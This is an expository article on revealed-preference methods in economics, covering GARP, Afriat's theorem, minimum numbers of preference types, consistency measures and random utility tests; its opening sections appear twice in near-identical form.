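# Bounding the number of preference types in choice data with revealed-preference tests

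## What it means to count preference types

Revealed preference is a method from economics for inferring what people prefer from what they choose. An analyst who knows which options a person had and which one they chose infers that the person ranks the chosen option at least as high as the others. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938, and its classic use is to check whether a single fixed ranking could explain all of one consumer's purchases.

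The same reasoning applies to a group. If we pool the choices of several hundred people and treat them as one person's, often no single ranking will explain them all. Economists call the smallest number of rankings that can explain them the minimum number of preference types. If three rankings are enough and two are not, the group has at least three different preferences, as long as nobody made a mistake. Defining exactly what this number measures requires some tools, most of which economists developed to study a single shopper.

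### Bundles bought at given prices

A consumer facing prices p buys a bundle x, meaning some quantity of each good, at a cost of p·x. If another bundle y would have cost no more (p·x ≥ p·y), the consumer could have bought y but chose x, so x is *directly revealed preferred* to y. If y would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the consumer could have bought y and had money left over to improve on it.

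*Revealed Differences*, by Castillo and Freer, gives an example with two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann buys 1 unit of one good and 0.75 of another at prices of 0.25 and 1, spending 1.00. Ben buys 2 units and 0.5 units of the same goods at prices of 1 and 0.5, spending 2.25. Ben's bundle also costs exactly 1.00 at Ann's prices, so she could have bought it instead. Ann's bundle costs 1.375 at Ben's prices, so he could have bought it and had money left over. A ranking of bundles on which more is better can explain either purchase alone, but no single such ranking can explain both.

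The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP) rules out this kind of direct contradiction between two choices. If x is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then whoever bought y must have been unable to afford x. Cherchye, Saelens and Tuncer note in *From unobserved to observed preference heterogeneity* that checking WARP is enough when there are only two goods. With three or more goods, choices can form a longer cycle in which one puts x over y, another y over z, and another z over x, even though no two of them contradict each other.

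So analysts chain the comparisons together. A bundle x is *indirectly revealed preferred* to z if a sequence of direct comparisons leads from x to z. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that no such chain end with a bundle that is strictly and directly revealed preferred to the one the chain began with. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, trace the axioms from Samuelson's weak axiom (WARP), which ignores transitivity, to Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950, which accounts for transitivity but does not allow indifference, and then to GARP, which Hal Varian proposed in 1982. Because GARP rules out only strict reversals, two people who face the same prices with the same budget and buy different bundles violate WARP but not GARP, since someone indifferent between the two bundles might have bought either.

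### Afriat's theorem

A set of choices is *rationalizable* if maximizing one preference ordering, or one utility function (a function that gives better-liked bundles higher numbers), explains all of them. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything, so a constant utility function rationalizes every data set. For the definition to rule anything out, it needs a further condition, usually local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the consumer likes better.

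With that condition in place, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the following four statements about a finite set of purchases are either all true or all false:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference rationalizes the data.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per observation, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of observations s and t.
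4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the data.

In the inequalities of the third statement, uₜ can be read as the utility of the bundle in observation t, and λₜ as the utility the consumer would have gained from one more unit of money. The inequalities then require that the utility of xₛ exceed that of xₜ by at most the extra cost of xₛ at t's prices, multiplied by λₜ. For Ann and Ben, the inequality at Ann's prices is u(Ben) ≤ u(Ann) + 0, since the two bundles cost the same at those prices. At Ben's prices it is u(Ann) ≤ u(Ben) − 0.875λ(Ben). Together these imply u(Ben) ≤ u(Ben) − 0.875λ(Ben), which is impossible because λ(Ben) is positive. If the data pass the test, the same numbers define a utility function that explains the choices. Under this function, the utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all the observations.

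This is why the test needs no functional form. If an economist fits a particular utility function to pooled purchases and it fits badly, the shoppers may have different preferences or the function may be wrong, and the bad fit alone doesn't settle which. If the pooled purchases violate GARP, no single utility function can rationalize them, except one that lets consumers be satiated. It also follows, as Crawford and De Rock observe, that concavity has no testable consequences in data like these, because whenever any non-satiated utility function fits, a concave one does too. Passing the test shows that one preference could lie behind the purchases, but it reveals only a limited amount about that preference, because many utility functions usually rationalize the same purchases.

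### Comparisons between two items

A lot of choice data doesn't include prices. For example, a person might compare two photographs or two chatbot answers and say which is better. The choice set is just the pair, so the chosen item is revealed preferred to the rejected one. If the analyst treats every answer as a strict preference, no assumption like non-satiation is needed, because strictness already rules out a person who is indifferent to everything.

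Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. If the arrows form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them, because it would have to place some item above itself. If they form no cycle, we can build a ranking that agrees with all of them. At least one item has never lost, because otherwise we could keep stepping from loser to winner forever, and with finitely many items we would eventually revisit one, completing a cycle. We put an item that has never lost at the top, remove it and its arrows, and repeat with the remaining items. So pairwise comparisons are rationalizable exactly when they contain no cycle, which is GARP with every link strict.

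Two answers contradict each other only when they rank the same pair in opposite ways. Any other contradiction requires a cycle of three or more answers (A over B, B over C, C over A), which can occur only if the questions share enough items to form one. If a thousand people each compare a different pair, and no item appears in more than one pair, no cycle is possible, however much their preferences differ.

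### Types, partitions and the smallest number

Afriat's theorem also applies to purchases made by different people. If a group's pooled choices are rationalizable, one preference could have produced them all, and the group is called a *preference type*, though its members need not actually share a preference. A *consistent partition* divides everybody into non-overlapping groups of this kind. Cherchye and colleagues, who work with a single choice from each of N people, note that the number of groups must lie between 1 and N, and that if some number suffices, so does any larger number up to N. Only the smallest sufficient number is therefore informative, and it is called the minimum number of types.

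When the data include several choices from each person, a consistent partition exists only if each person's own choices satisfy GARP, because a person whose choices violate GARP makes any group they join violate it too. Seror (2026), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, has to either restrict his method to people who meet this condition or loosen the test.

The minimum number of groups in a consistent partition is a lower bound on the number of distinct preferences. If the population holds K preferences and everyone always picks what they like best, grouping people by their true preference gives a consistent partition into K groups. The smallest consistent partition therefore has at most K groups.

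There is no matching argument in the other direction, and the count can fall far short of K, largely because of what people could afford. If a rich household buys a bundle that a poor one could not have paid for, the poor household's purchase reveals nothing about that bundle, and the two purchases cannot be inconsistent with each other, whatever the households' tastes. In 26 months of grocery purchases by 480 US households, Seror found that the average probability of two households' choices satisfying GARP together was 0.99. When he instead sorted the whole population into consistent groups, repeatedly and on random subsamples, two households landed in the same group only about 37% of the time. I'd be wary of reading the 37% as the share of pairs with the same tastes, because households that could share a group may still be put in different ones.

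## What it means to count preference types

Revealed preference is a method from economics for inferring what people prefer from what they choose. An analyst who knows which options a person had and which one they chose infers that the person ranks the chosen option at least as high as the others. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938, and its classic use is to check whether a single fixed ranking could explain all of one consumer's purchases.

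The same reasoning applies to a group. If we pool the choices of several hundred people and treat them as one person's, often no single ranking can explain them all. The minimum number of preference types is the smallest number of rankings that together can explain every choice. If three rankings are enough and two are not, the group has at least three different preferences, assuming nobody made a mistake. Stating exactly what this number measures requires some formal tools, most of which economists developed to study a single shopper.

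### Bundles bought at given prices

A consumer facing prices p buys a bundle x, which is some quantity of each good, at a total cost of p·x. If another bundle y would have cost no more (p·x ≥ p·y), the consumer chose x when y was affordable, so x is *directly revealed preferred* to y. If y would have cost less, the preference is strict, because the consumer could have bought y and used the leftover money to improve on it.

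Castillo and Freer's *Revealed Differences* gives an example with two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann buys 1 unit of one good and 0.75 of another at prices of 0.25 and 1, spending 1.00. Ben buys 2 units of the first good and 0.5 of the second at prices of 1 and 0.5, spending 2.25. Ben's bundle also costs 1.00 at Ann's prices, so she could have bought it instead. Ann's bundle costs 1.375 at Ben's prices, so he could have bought it and had 0.875 left over. A ranking on which more is better could produce either purchase alone, but no single such ranking could produce both.

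The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP) rules out this kind of contradiction between two choices. If x is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then whoever bought y must have been unable to afford x. With only two goods, checking WARP is enough, as Cherchye, Saelens and Tuncer note in *From unobserved to observed preference heterogeneity*. With three or more goods, choices can form a longer cycle in which x is revealed preferred to y, y to z, and z to x, even though no two choices violate WARP.

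So analysts chain the comparisons together. A bundle x is *indirectly revealed preferred* to z if a sequence of direct comparisons leads from x to z. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that no such chain ends with a bundle that is strictly and directly revealed preferred to the one the chain began with. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) traces the axioms from Samuelson's weak axiom (WARP), which ignores transitivity, to Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950, which includes transitivity but doesn't allow indifference, and then to GARP, which Hal Varian introduced in 1982. Because GARP rules out only strict reversals, two people who face the same prices with the same budget and buy different bundles violate WARP but not GARP, since someone indifferent between the two bundles might have bought either.

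### Afriat's theorem

A set of choices is *rationalizable* if maximizing one preference ordering, or one utility function (a function that gives better-liked bundles higher numbers), explains all of the choices. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that without a further condition, every data set is rationalizable. A consumer who is indifferent between all bundles has a constant utility function and might buy anything. The usual further condition is local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the consumer likes better.

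With that condition in place, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the following four statements about a finite set of purchases are either all true or all false:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference rationalizes the data.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per observation, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of observations s and t.
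4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the data.

In the inequalities of the third statement, uₜ can be read as the utility of the bundle in observation t, and λₜ as the extra utility the consumer would have got from one more unit of money in that situation. The inequalities then mean that the utility of bundle xₛ can exceed that of xₜ by at most its extra cost at t's prices, converted into utility. For Ann and Ben, the inequality at Ann's prices is u(Ben) ≤ u(Ann) + 0, since the two bundles cost her the same. At Ben's prices it is u(Ann) ≤ u(Ben) − 0.875λ(Ben). Together they require Ben's utility to be no greater than itself minus a positive amount, which is impossible. When the data do satisfy the inequalities, the same numbers give a utility function that explains the choices. Its value at any bundle x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x −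 xₜ) over all the observations.

This is why the test needs no functional form. If an economist fits a particular utility function to pooled purchases and it fits badly, the shoppers may differ or the function may be wrong, and the bad fit alone doesn't show which. If the pooled purchases violate GARP, no non-satiated utility function can rationalize them, whatever its form. It also follows, as Crawford and De Rock observe, that concavity has no testable consequences in data like these, because whenever any non-satiated preference fits, a concave one does too. Passing the test shows that one preference could explain the purchases, but it reveals only a limited amount about that preference, because a great many utility functions usually rationalize the same purchases.

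### Comparisons between two items

A lot of choice data has no prices. A person might compare two photographs, or two answers from a chatbot, and pick the better one. The pair is the whole choice set, so the item they pick is revealed preferred to the one they reject. If the analyst treats every answer as a strict preference, they don't need an assumption like non-satiation, because strictness already rules out a person who is indifferent to everything.

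Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. If the arrows form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them, because it would have to place some item above itself. If there is no cycle, at least one of the finitely many items has never lost; otherwise one could keep stepping from an item to one that beat it until an item repeated, which would make a cycle. Placing an item that has never lost at the top, removing it and its arrows, and repeating with the remaining items produces a ranking that agrees with every comparison. So pairwise comparisons are rationalizable exactly when they contain no cycle, which is GARP with every link strict.

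Two answers contradict each other directly only when they rank the same pair in opposite ways. Any other contradiction requires a cycle of three or more answers (A over B, B over C, C over A), which can occur only if the questions share enough items to complete it. If a thousand people each compare a different pair, and no item appears in more than one pair, no cycle is possible, however much their preferences differ.

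### Types, partitions and the smallest number

Afriat's theorem does not require the purchases to come from one person. If the pooled choices of a group are rationalizable, one preference could have produced them all, and the group is called a *preference type*, though its members may have different preferences. A *consistent partition* divides everybody into non-overlapping preference types. Cherchye and colleagues, who work with a single choice from each of N people, note that the number of groups must lie between 1 and N, and that if some number suffices, so does any larger number up to N. Only the smallest sufficient number is therefore informative, and it is called the minimum number of types.

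When an analyst has several choices from each person, a partition into GARP-consistent groups exists only if each person's own choices satisfy GARP. A person whose choices violate it makes any group they join violate it too, even a group of one. Seror (2026), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, notes that his own method has the same constraint, so where people routinely violate GARP, the analyst has to leave out the inconsistent samples or loosen the test.

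The minimum number of groups in a consistent partition is a lower bound on the number of distinct preferences in the population. If the population holds K preferences and everyone always picks what they like best, grouping people by preference gives a consistent partition into K groups. The smallest consistent partition therefore has at most K groups.

The count can fall far short of K, largely because of what people could afford. If a rich household buys a bundle that a poor one could not have afforded, the poor household's purchase reveals nothing about that bundle, so the two purchases cannot contradict each other, whatever the households' tastes. Seror, using 26 months of grocery purchases by 480 US households, found that the average probability of two households' choices satisfying GARP together was 0.99. When he instead sorted the whole population into consistent groups, repeatedly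 using random subsamples, two households landed in the same group only about 37% of the time. Households that could share a group may still end up apart, so 37% is not the share of pairs with the same tastes, but it suggests how little a check of two households at a time can detect.

Better data would not always reveal the true number of preference types. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, gives an example with three items and three true rankings: x₁ over x₂ over x₃, x₁ over x₃ over x₂, and x₃ over x₂ over x₁. Suppose the analyst sees error-free choices from every possible set of these items but doesn't know which ranking produced each choice. The first ranking and its reverse explain every choice, so the count is two even though there are three true rankings. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, makes a related criticism of the whole approach: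 it finds only the minimal heterogeneity the data require. She instead bounds, from below and above, how many pairs of bundles two people could rank in opposite orders.

The lower-bound argument assumed that each person has one stable preference and always acts on it correctly. If someone's tastes change between observations, their choices may contradict each other, and the analyst will wrongly classify that person as inconsistent. Mistakes are a bigger problem. Liang describes a chooser who has a single preference but occasionally makes mistakes. One ranking explains nearly all of this person's choices, but explaining every choice may take many rankings. When the data contain mistakes, the count can exceed the true number of preferences, so it is no longer a lower bound.

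### Splitting choices or splitting people

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, start with one decision maker whose choices no single ranking explains. Their example, from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, is a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs, perhaps because frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen. Two rankings account for this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. They look for the smallest set of strict rankings such that every choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. With m items, m − 1 rankings always suffice, and when m is large, almost all possible patterns of choices need that many. They therefore treat an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it uses.

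Some methods divide up one person's choices. Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, divide up consumers, looking for the fewest preference types that perfectly rationalize a whole survey. The two approaches can give different counts when the analyst has several choices from each person, because dividing people keeps all of a person's choices in the same group. Any consistent partition of people is also a consistent way to split the choices, so the minimum count for choices can never exceed the minimum count for people. If the analyst sees only one choice from each person, the two counts are the same.

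The count can depend on how many comparisons each person answers. For any pair of items, a ranking and its reverse put different items on top, so together they can explain any answer. If a thousand people answer one comparison each, the count is therefore one or two, no matter how many different preferences they hold. Suppose instead that the three kinds of people in Liang's example each answer all three possible comparisons. Those who rank x₁ over x₃ over x₂ agree with neither of the two rankings that sufficed before, so the count rises to three, which is correct.

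Castillo and Freer counted types in data from an experiment in which 1,182 Dutch participants each divided money between two risky assets 25 times. When they treated the 29,550 choices as if each came from a different person, they needed only 11 types. When they kept each participant's choices together and used their own criterion, which allows for some inconsistency, they got 131. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the criterion changed along with the unit. Still, almost 40% of the participants were inconsistent enough to waste more than a tenth of their budget on a standard measure, and Castillo and Freer conclude that some of the 11 types must contain budgets on which choices could not have violated GARP.

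Economists tested whether consumers share the same preferences before they counted types of preferences. In *Testing Data for Consistency with Revealed Preference*, Gross (1995) estimated how much of their spending consumers would be wasting if they all shared one utility function, and concluded that people in a 1976 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US household survey, did not share one. Famulari (1995) measured the fraction of comparisons that violate GARP among bundles with similar total spending, and found that similar households were generally consistent with common preferences. These results conflict less than they seem to, because even a modest rate of violations rules out a single utility function for everyone. Counting began with the study of individuals. In 1954 Kenneth May asked how many preferences are needed to explain one person's inconsistent choices,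 and in 2002 Kalai and colleagues studied the minimum number. Crawford and Pendakur applied this count to a population and found that four or five types were enough to explain 500 observations.

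## Testing whether one preference fits everyone

Before counting types, an analyst should test whether one is enough by checking whether the group's pooled choices satisfy GARP. If they do, the minimum number of types is one. A computer can check this quickly even for large groups. The result is harder to interpret, because pooled choices can violate GARP even when people have the same tastes, and can satisfy it even when their tastes are very different.

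### Running the test

The analyst first tests each person's choices separately and sets aside anyone whose choices are inconsistent on their own, because including them would make any pool fail. Such people are common. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, using an experiment and 24 months of their meat and vegetable purchases. In the experiment, each customer divided 100 tokens between two accounts 22 times, at varying exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, could pay out. Only 28.2% of the customers satisfied GARP in the experiment, and only 15.5% did in their supermarket purchases. If the researchers had pooled all the experimental choices without this first step, the pool would have failed because of the roughly 760 people who violated GARP individually,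 whether or not the customers' tastes differed.

Next, the analyst pools the choices of everyone who passed and numbers them, ignoring who made each one. For each pair of choices i and j, the analyst calculates pᵢ·xⱼ, the cost of bundle j at the prices in choice i, and compares it with the amount spent in choice i.

Take two households and two goods. Household 1 faces prices of (1, 2) and buys (2, 4). Household 2 faces prices of (2, 1) and buys (4, 2). The costs are:

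| | Household 1's bundle (2, 4) | Household 2's bundle (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| At household 1's prices (1, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| At household 2's prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 |

Each household spends 10 and could have bought the other's bundle for 8. If more is better, household 1 strictly prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2) and household 2 strictly prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4), so no single preference fits both.

The cost table shows only direct comparisons. To find chains, the analyst makes a second table, with a 1 in row i, column j if xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ and a 0 otherwise, and runs Stephen Warshall's 1962 algorithm on it. For each choice k in turn, the algorithm checks every pair i and j. If row i has a 1 in column k and row k has a 1 in column j, a chain leads from i to j through k, so the algorithm puts a 1 in row i, column j. After the last k, the table has a 1 wherever a chain of any length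 leads from i to j. GARP fails if a chain leads from some i to some j and bundle i would have cost strictly less than bundle j at j's prices.

Three households buying three goods show why this step matters. Each spends 4:

| | Household 1's bundle (1, 2, 0) | Household 2's bundle (0, 1, 2) | Household 3's bundle (2, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At household 1's prices (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| At household 2's prices (1, 2, 1) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
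| At household 3's prices (1, 1, 2) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

No two of these households contradict each other. Household 1 could have afforded household 2's bundle, for example, but household 2 could not have afforded household 1's. At k = 2, the algorithm finds that household 1's bundle is preferred to household 2's and household 2's to household 3's, so it records household 1's bundle as preferred to household 3's. But household 3 spent 4 on its own bundle when household 1's would have cost 3, so the pool violates GARP. Kitamura and Stoye's *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) uses the same three budgets, scaled down, as the simplest case in which checking pairs is not enough.

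Warshall's algorithm takes about n³ steps for n choices, or about 26 trillion for the 29,550 choices that Castillo and Freer pooled. Kitamura and Stoye point to a newer algorithm by Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma whose number of steps is proportional to n², which is under a billion here. An analyst can also use linear programming to look for numbers that satisfy Afriat's inequalities, but the number of inequalities grows with n² too, and a linear program with hundreds of millions of constraints is much harder to solve than a search for cycles. When the data are comparisons between two items, there are no costs to work out. The computer follows the arrows from winners to losers until it returns to an item it has already passed on the same path or runs out of arrows.

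### What a rejection shows

If the pooled choices violate GARP, then, barring mistakes, the group holds at least two preferences. The violation doesn't show how many preferences there are or how many people disagree, since a single contradiction between two households in a sample of ten thousand is enough to cause it. It also doesn't show which household differs from the others. In the three-household example, removing any one household leaves two whose choices one preference can explain.

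The violation may also come from something other than differences in taste, such as mistakes. Checking each person's choices first removes people who contradict themselves, but someone who made only one choice can't contradict themselves, so the analyst can't tell from that choice alone whether it was a mistake.

Another possible cause is goods that the analyst doesn't see. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) point out in *Revealed Price Preference* that applying GARP to only some purchases assumes *weak separability*, meaning that how someone ranks bundles of the observed goods doesn't depend on what else they consume. Suppose two households have identical preferences over everything, but one eats out more and gets most of its meat in restaurants. It may then buy relatively more vegetables at the supermarket, and the two households' combined grocery purchases may violate GARP. Chen and colleagues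 have to assume weak separability to test meat and vegetable purchases separately from other goods.

Errors in measured prices can also create contradictions or hide them. Chen and colleagues calculate each customer's monthly price of "meat" by dividing the customer's spending on it, at shelf prices, by its weight. A customer who switches from mince to steak therefore seems to face a higher price, even though no shelf price has changed. Chen and colleagues do observe each customer's own transactions. They note that earlier work with scanner data assumed that every customer paid the same price for an item, or even for a whole category of items.

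### Grading a failure

One contradiction is enough for a rejection, so analysts usually want to know how badly the data fail. The Houtman–Maks measure, proposed in 1985, is the largest share of the data that a single preference can explain. It is one half for the two households above and two thirds for the three. With several choices per person, the analyst must choose between dropping individual choices and dropping whole people. Dropping people gives the size of the largest possible preference type. Some of the partition algorithms in the next section start by finding that type.

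The Houtman–Maks measure can be very hard to compute. Finding it means finding the fewest observations whose removal breaks every contradictory cycle, and shopping data can contain any pattern of cycles. Any set of points with arrows between them can be turned into shopping data. Each point i becomes a shopper who buys one unit of good i at a price of 1. For shopper i, good j costs 0.5 if there is an arrow from i to j, and 2 if there isn't. Then i's bundle is revealed preferred to j's exactly when there is an arrow from i to j. So a method that always computed the measure quickly would also quickly find the fewest points to remove from any such drawing to leave it without cycles. That problem is on Richard Karp's 1972 list of NP-complete problems, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of it quickly.

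This construction needs as many goods as shoppers, so data with few goods may be easier to handle. One person's 22 choices have about 4.2 million subsets, which a computer can check one by one, but the 1,055 customers' experimental choices total 23,210 when pooled, so an analyst would have to use integer programming or accept an approximation. If the analyst removes choices by a rule of thumb until the rest pass the test, the share that remains is a lower bound on the true measure.

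Afriat's critical cost efficiency index shrinks everyone's budget instead of dropping choices. For a number e between 0 and 1, it counts xᵢ as revealed preferred to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than e times what i spent. The index is the highest e below which no contradictions remain. In the two-household example, e = 0.8 shrinks each budget from 10 to 8, which is what the other household's bundle costs. Each bundle is then only weakly preferred to the other, which indifference between them could explain. At any higher e both preferences are strict and the contradiction returns, so the index is 0.8. For the three-household cycle it is 0.75.

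In borderline cases, data can violate GARP and still have an index of 1, which economists usually read as meaning that the data satisfy GARP. Ann and Ben's choices in the previous section violate GARP, but their index is 1 because Ben's bundle cost exactly as much as Ann spent, so even the slightest cut to her budget makes it unaffordable for her.

The index takes little computation. A comparison between i and j can change only when e passes the ratio of pᵢ·xⱼ to pᵢ·xᵢ, so the analyst needs to consider at most n² values of e. They can sort these values and run a binary search, with one GARP test per step. With a thousand choices there are up to a million values, and the search takes about 20 tests.

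These two measures can differ greatly for the same pool. Suppose we add a thousand households to the original two, all consistent with one another and with each of those two. The Houtman–Maks measure rises from one half to 1,001 out of 1,002. The efficiency index stays at 0.8 because it depends on the worst cycle, which is still there. I expect the Houtman–Maks measure to be more useful for pools, since a low efficiency index may come from two unusual people. For comparisons between two items, only the Houtman–Maks measure is available, because there are no budgets to shrink.

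The efficiency index also means something different for a pool. Analysts often read an index of 0.95 for one person as a sign that the person wasted up to 5% of their money. But our two households may each have bought exactly what they liked best and wasted nothing. Their pooled index of 0.8 measures only how far an analyst has to relax the test to treat them as one person. A later section uses the index as an allowance for error.

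Chen and colleagues found that the two measures tend to agree among individuals, with a rank correlation of 0.76 in the experiment and 0.70 in the supermarket. But on either measure, people's consistency in the experiment was almost uncorrelated with their consistency in the supermarket. So an analyst can't use consistency scores from one set of choices to decide whom to exclude from another.

### When a pass is informative

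A group that includes both rich and poor households may pass the test even if their preferences differ. Two choices can contradict each other only if the budget lines cross and each household chooses from the part of its own line that the other could have afforded. If household 2 had 30 to spend instead of 10, household 1 could not afford any bundle on household 2's budget line. Even the cheapest one at household 1's prices, 15 units of the first good, would cost more than household 1 has.

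Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 measuring the test's power by simulation. Analysts replace every choice with one drawn at random from the same budget line, test the result, and repeat this many times. The power is the share of these random data sets that violate GARP. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea of random shoppers to Gary Becker, who in 1962 described consumers choosing randomly on their budget lines.

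We can calculate the test's power by hand for the original two households. Household 2 can afford household 1's bundle with money to spare if household 1 spends less than a third of its budget on the first good. Household 1 can likewise afford household 2's bundle with money to spare if household 2 spends less than a third of its budget on the second good. If each household divides its budget at random, with every division equally likely, each condition holds with probability 1/3 and both hold with probability 1/9. Random shoppers would therefore pass the test about 89% of the time.

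*Predictive success*, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, is the share of real data sets that pass minus the share of random ones that do. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the theory of a single stable preference describes people no better than it describes random choice. If our two households had passed, the score would have been only 0.11.

A low pass rate can therefore be good evidence for rational choice. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 28.2% of people satisfied GARP. Among simulated random choices on the same budgets, only 1.5% had an efficiency index above 0.9, so at most 1.5% could have satisfied GARP. That makes predictive success at least 0.26.

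A high efficiency index can also be weak evidence of consistency. The average was similar in the experiment (0.941) and the supermarket (0.946). Chen and colleagues then shuffled each person's spending shares across that person's own budgets 10,000 times and recalculated the index. In the experiment, 77% of people scored higher than at least 95% of their shuffled versions, compared with only 23% in the supermarket.

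Tolerating mistakes makes the test easier for random choices to pass. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), an experimental study of whether people consider several decisions together or one at a time, reports that random choices would pass one of its tests 9.1% of the time with no errors allowed, 25.6% with one and 40.5% with two. An analyst who loosens the pooled test therefore has to rerun the random benchmark with the same tolerance.

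Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of choices, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Their proof assumes that relative prices stay within fixed limits and don't become more alike as goods are added.

Every cycle must contain at least one comparison, say of xᵢ with xⱼ, in which goods were on average more expensive for i than for j, relative to their budgets. For xᵢ to be revealed preferred to xⱼ, i must still have been able to afford bundle j, so j must have spent heavily on the goods that were cheap for i. With two goods, a random split of the budget often produces this pattern. With fifty, a random split nearly always spreads the money widely, so the cost of bundle j to i reflects the higher average prices and exceeds i's budget.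 Since every cycle needs such a comparison, cycles become rare as the number of goods grows.

Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with prices that vary about as much as they did in grocery data from Denver. With ten choices, more than 90% of random behaviour satisfies GARP once there are nine goods. With 50 choices, the test loses power more slowly as goods are added, but random behaviour still passes 95% of the time with 20 goods. Making prices more similar helps more than adding choices, because the budget lines then cross more often. With 25 choices, halving the spread of prices raises the number of goods at which 90% of random behaviour passes from 14 to 42. Pooling people should also help, since it adds choices. But the theorem holds the number of choices fixed and the simulations stop at 50, so neither shows how the test would do on a pool of thousands.

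Assuming more about preferences can restore some power. With 24 goods and ten choices, 99.96% of random behaviour satisfies GARP. If the analyst also assumes that preferences are weakly separable across six groups of four goods, and so requires GARP to hold within each group as well, only about 7% passes. But if real choices fail this stricter test, the reason may be that the separability assumption is wrong.

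Random choice is also an odd benchmark because real shoppers buy only a few of the thousands of products on sale, so a simulated shopper who spreads money over all of them becomes less realistic as the number of goods grows. In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller instead built artificial decision makers by taking, for each budget, a choice that one of the real participants had made. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) does the same with human participants and with repeated runs of a GPT language model. Across four kinds of task, between 95.4% and 99.8% of the artificial humans violated GARP, compared with between 7.9% and 26.3% of those built from the model's choices. The actual participants and model runs were highly consistent, so most of the artificial humans' violations probably came from combining choices by people with different tastes. If so, this benchmark is also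 a rough test of whether one preference fits everyone.

For comparisons between two items, the random benchmark is a coin flip for each answer. If the data contain one answer for each possible pair of m items, random answers contain no cycle with probability m!/2^(m(m−1)/2). That is 75% for three items, 12% for five, and about one in ten million for ten. If no two pairs share an item, random answers can never contain a cycle.

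### Testing for a mixture of preferences

The pooled GARP test has a strict null hypothesis, that one preference explains everyone's choices. An analyst can instead test whether everyone is rational while allowing tastes to vary, using a *random utility* model. These models assume that each person maximizes some utility function, that these functions can differ between people in any way, and that the people who face each budget come from the same population. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter worked out in 1991 what this implies for choice frequencies, and Kitamura and Stoye turned those implications into a statistical test.

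Suppose that many households face the prices (1, 2), many others face (2, 1), and all of them spend 10. The two budget lines cross at one point, which divides each line into an inner segment, which the people on the other budget could have afforded with money to spare, and an outer segment, which they could not. A household that would choose from the inner segment of both lines would contradict itself. That leaves three rational patterns, one in each column of this table:

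| Segment | Inner on line 1, outer on line 2 | Outer on line 1, inner on line 2 | Outer on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1, inner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Line 1, outer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Line 2, inner | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Line 2, outer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Kitamura and Stoye call a table like this A. In their notation, π lists the observed share of households on each line that chose from each segment, and ν lists the share of the population that follows each pattern. The choices fit a random utility model exactly when Aν = π for some ν with no negative entries.

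In this example, the top row requires the share of households choosing from the inner segment of line 1 to equal the share of the population that follows the first pattern. The third row requires the same for the inner segment of line 2 and the second pattern. Nobody follows both patterns, so the two observed shares can't add up to more than 1. If 60% of households on line 1 and 30% on line 2 choose from the inner segments, a population split 60%, 30% and 10% among the patterns fits the data. If the shares are 60% and 50%, no population fits because they add up to more than 1. The analyst doesn't need to observe the same household on both budgets.

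With more budgets, the lines or planes cut one another into more pieces, which Kitamura and Stoye call patches, and the number of rational patterns grows quickly. They applied the test to the UK Family Expenditure Survey from 1975 to 1999, using seven or eight years at a time and one budget per year. Their largest table had 78 rows and 336,467 columns. They built the tables by extending partial patterns one budget at a time and dropping a pattern as soon as it contained a contradiction, which took up to an hour on a laptop. The test statistic measures how far the observed frequencies are from the nearest set that some mixture of rational patterns could produce. They resample the data repeatedly to estimate how large this distance would be by chance alone.

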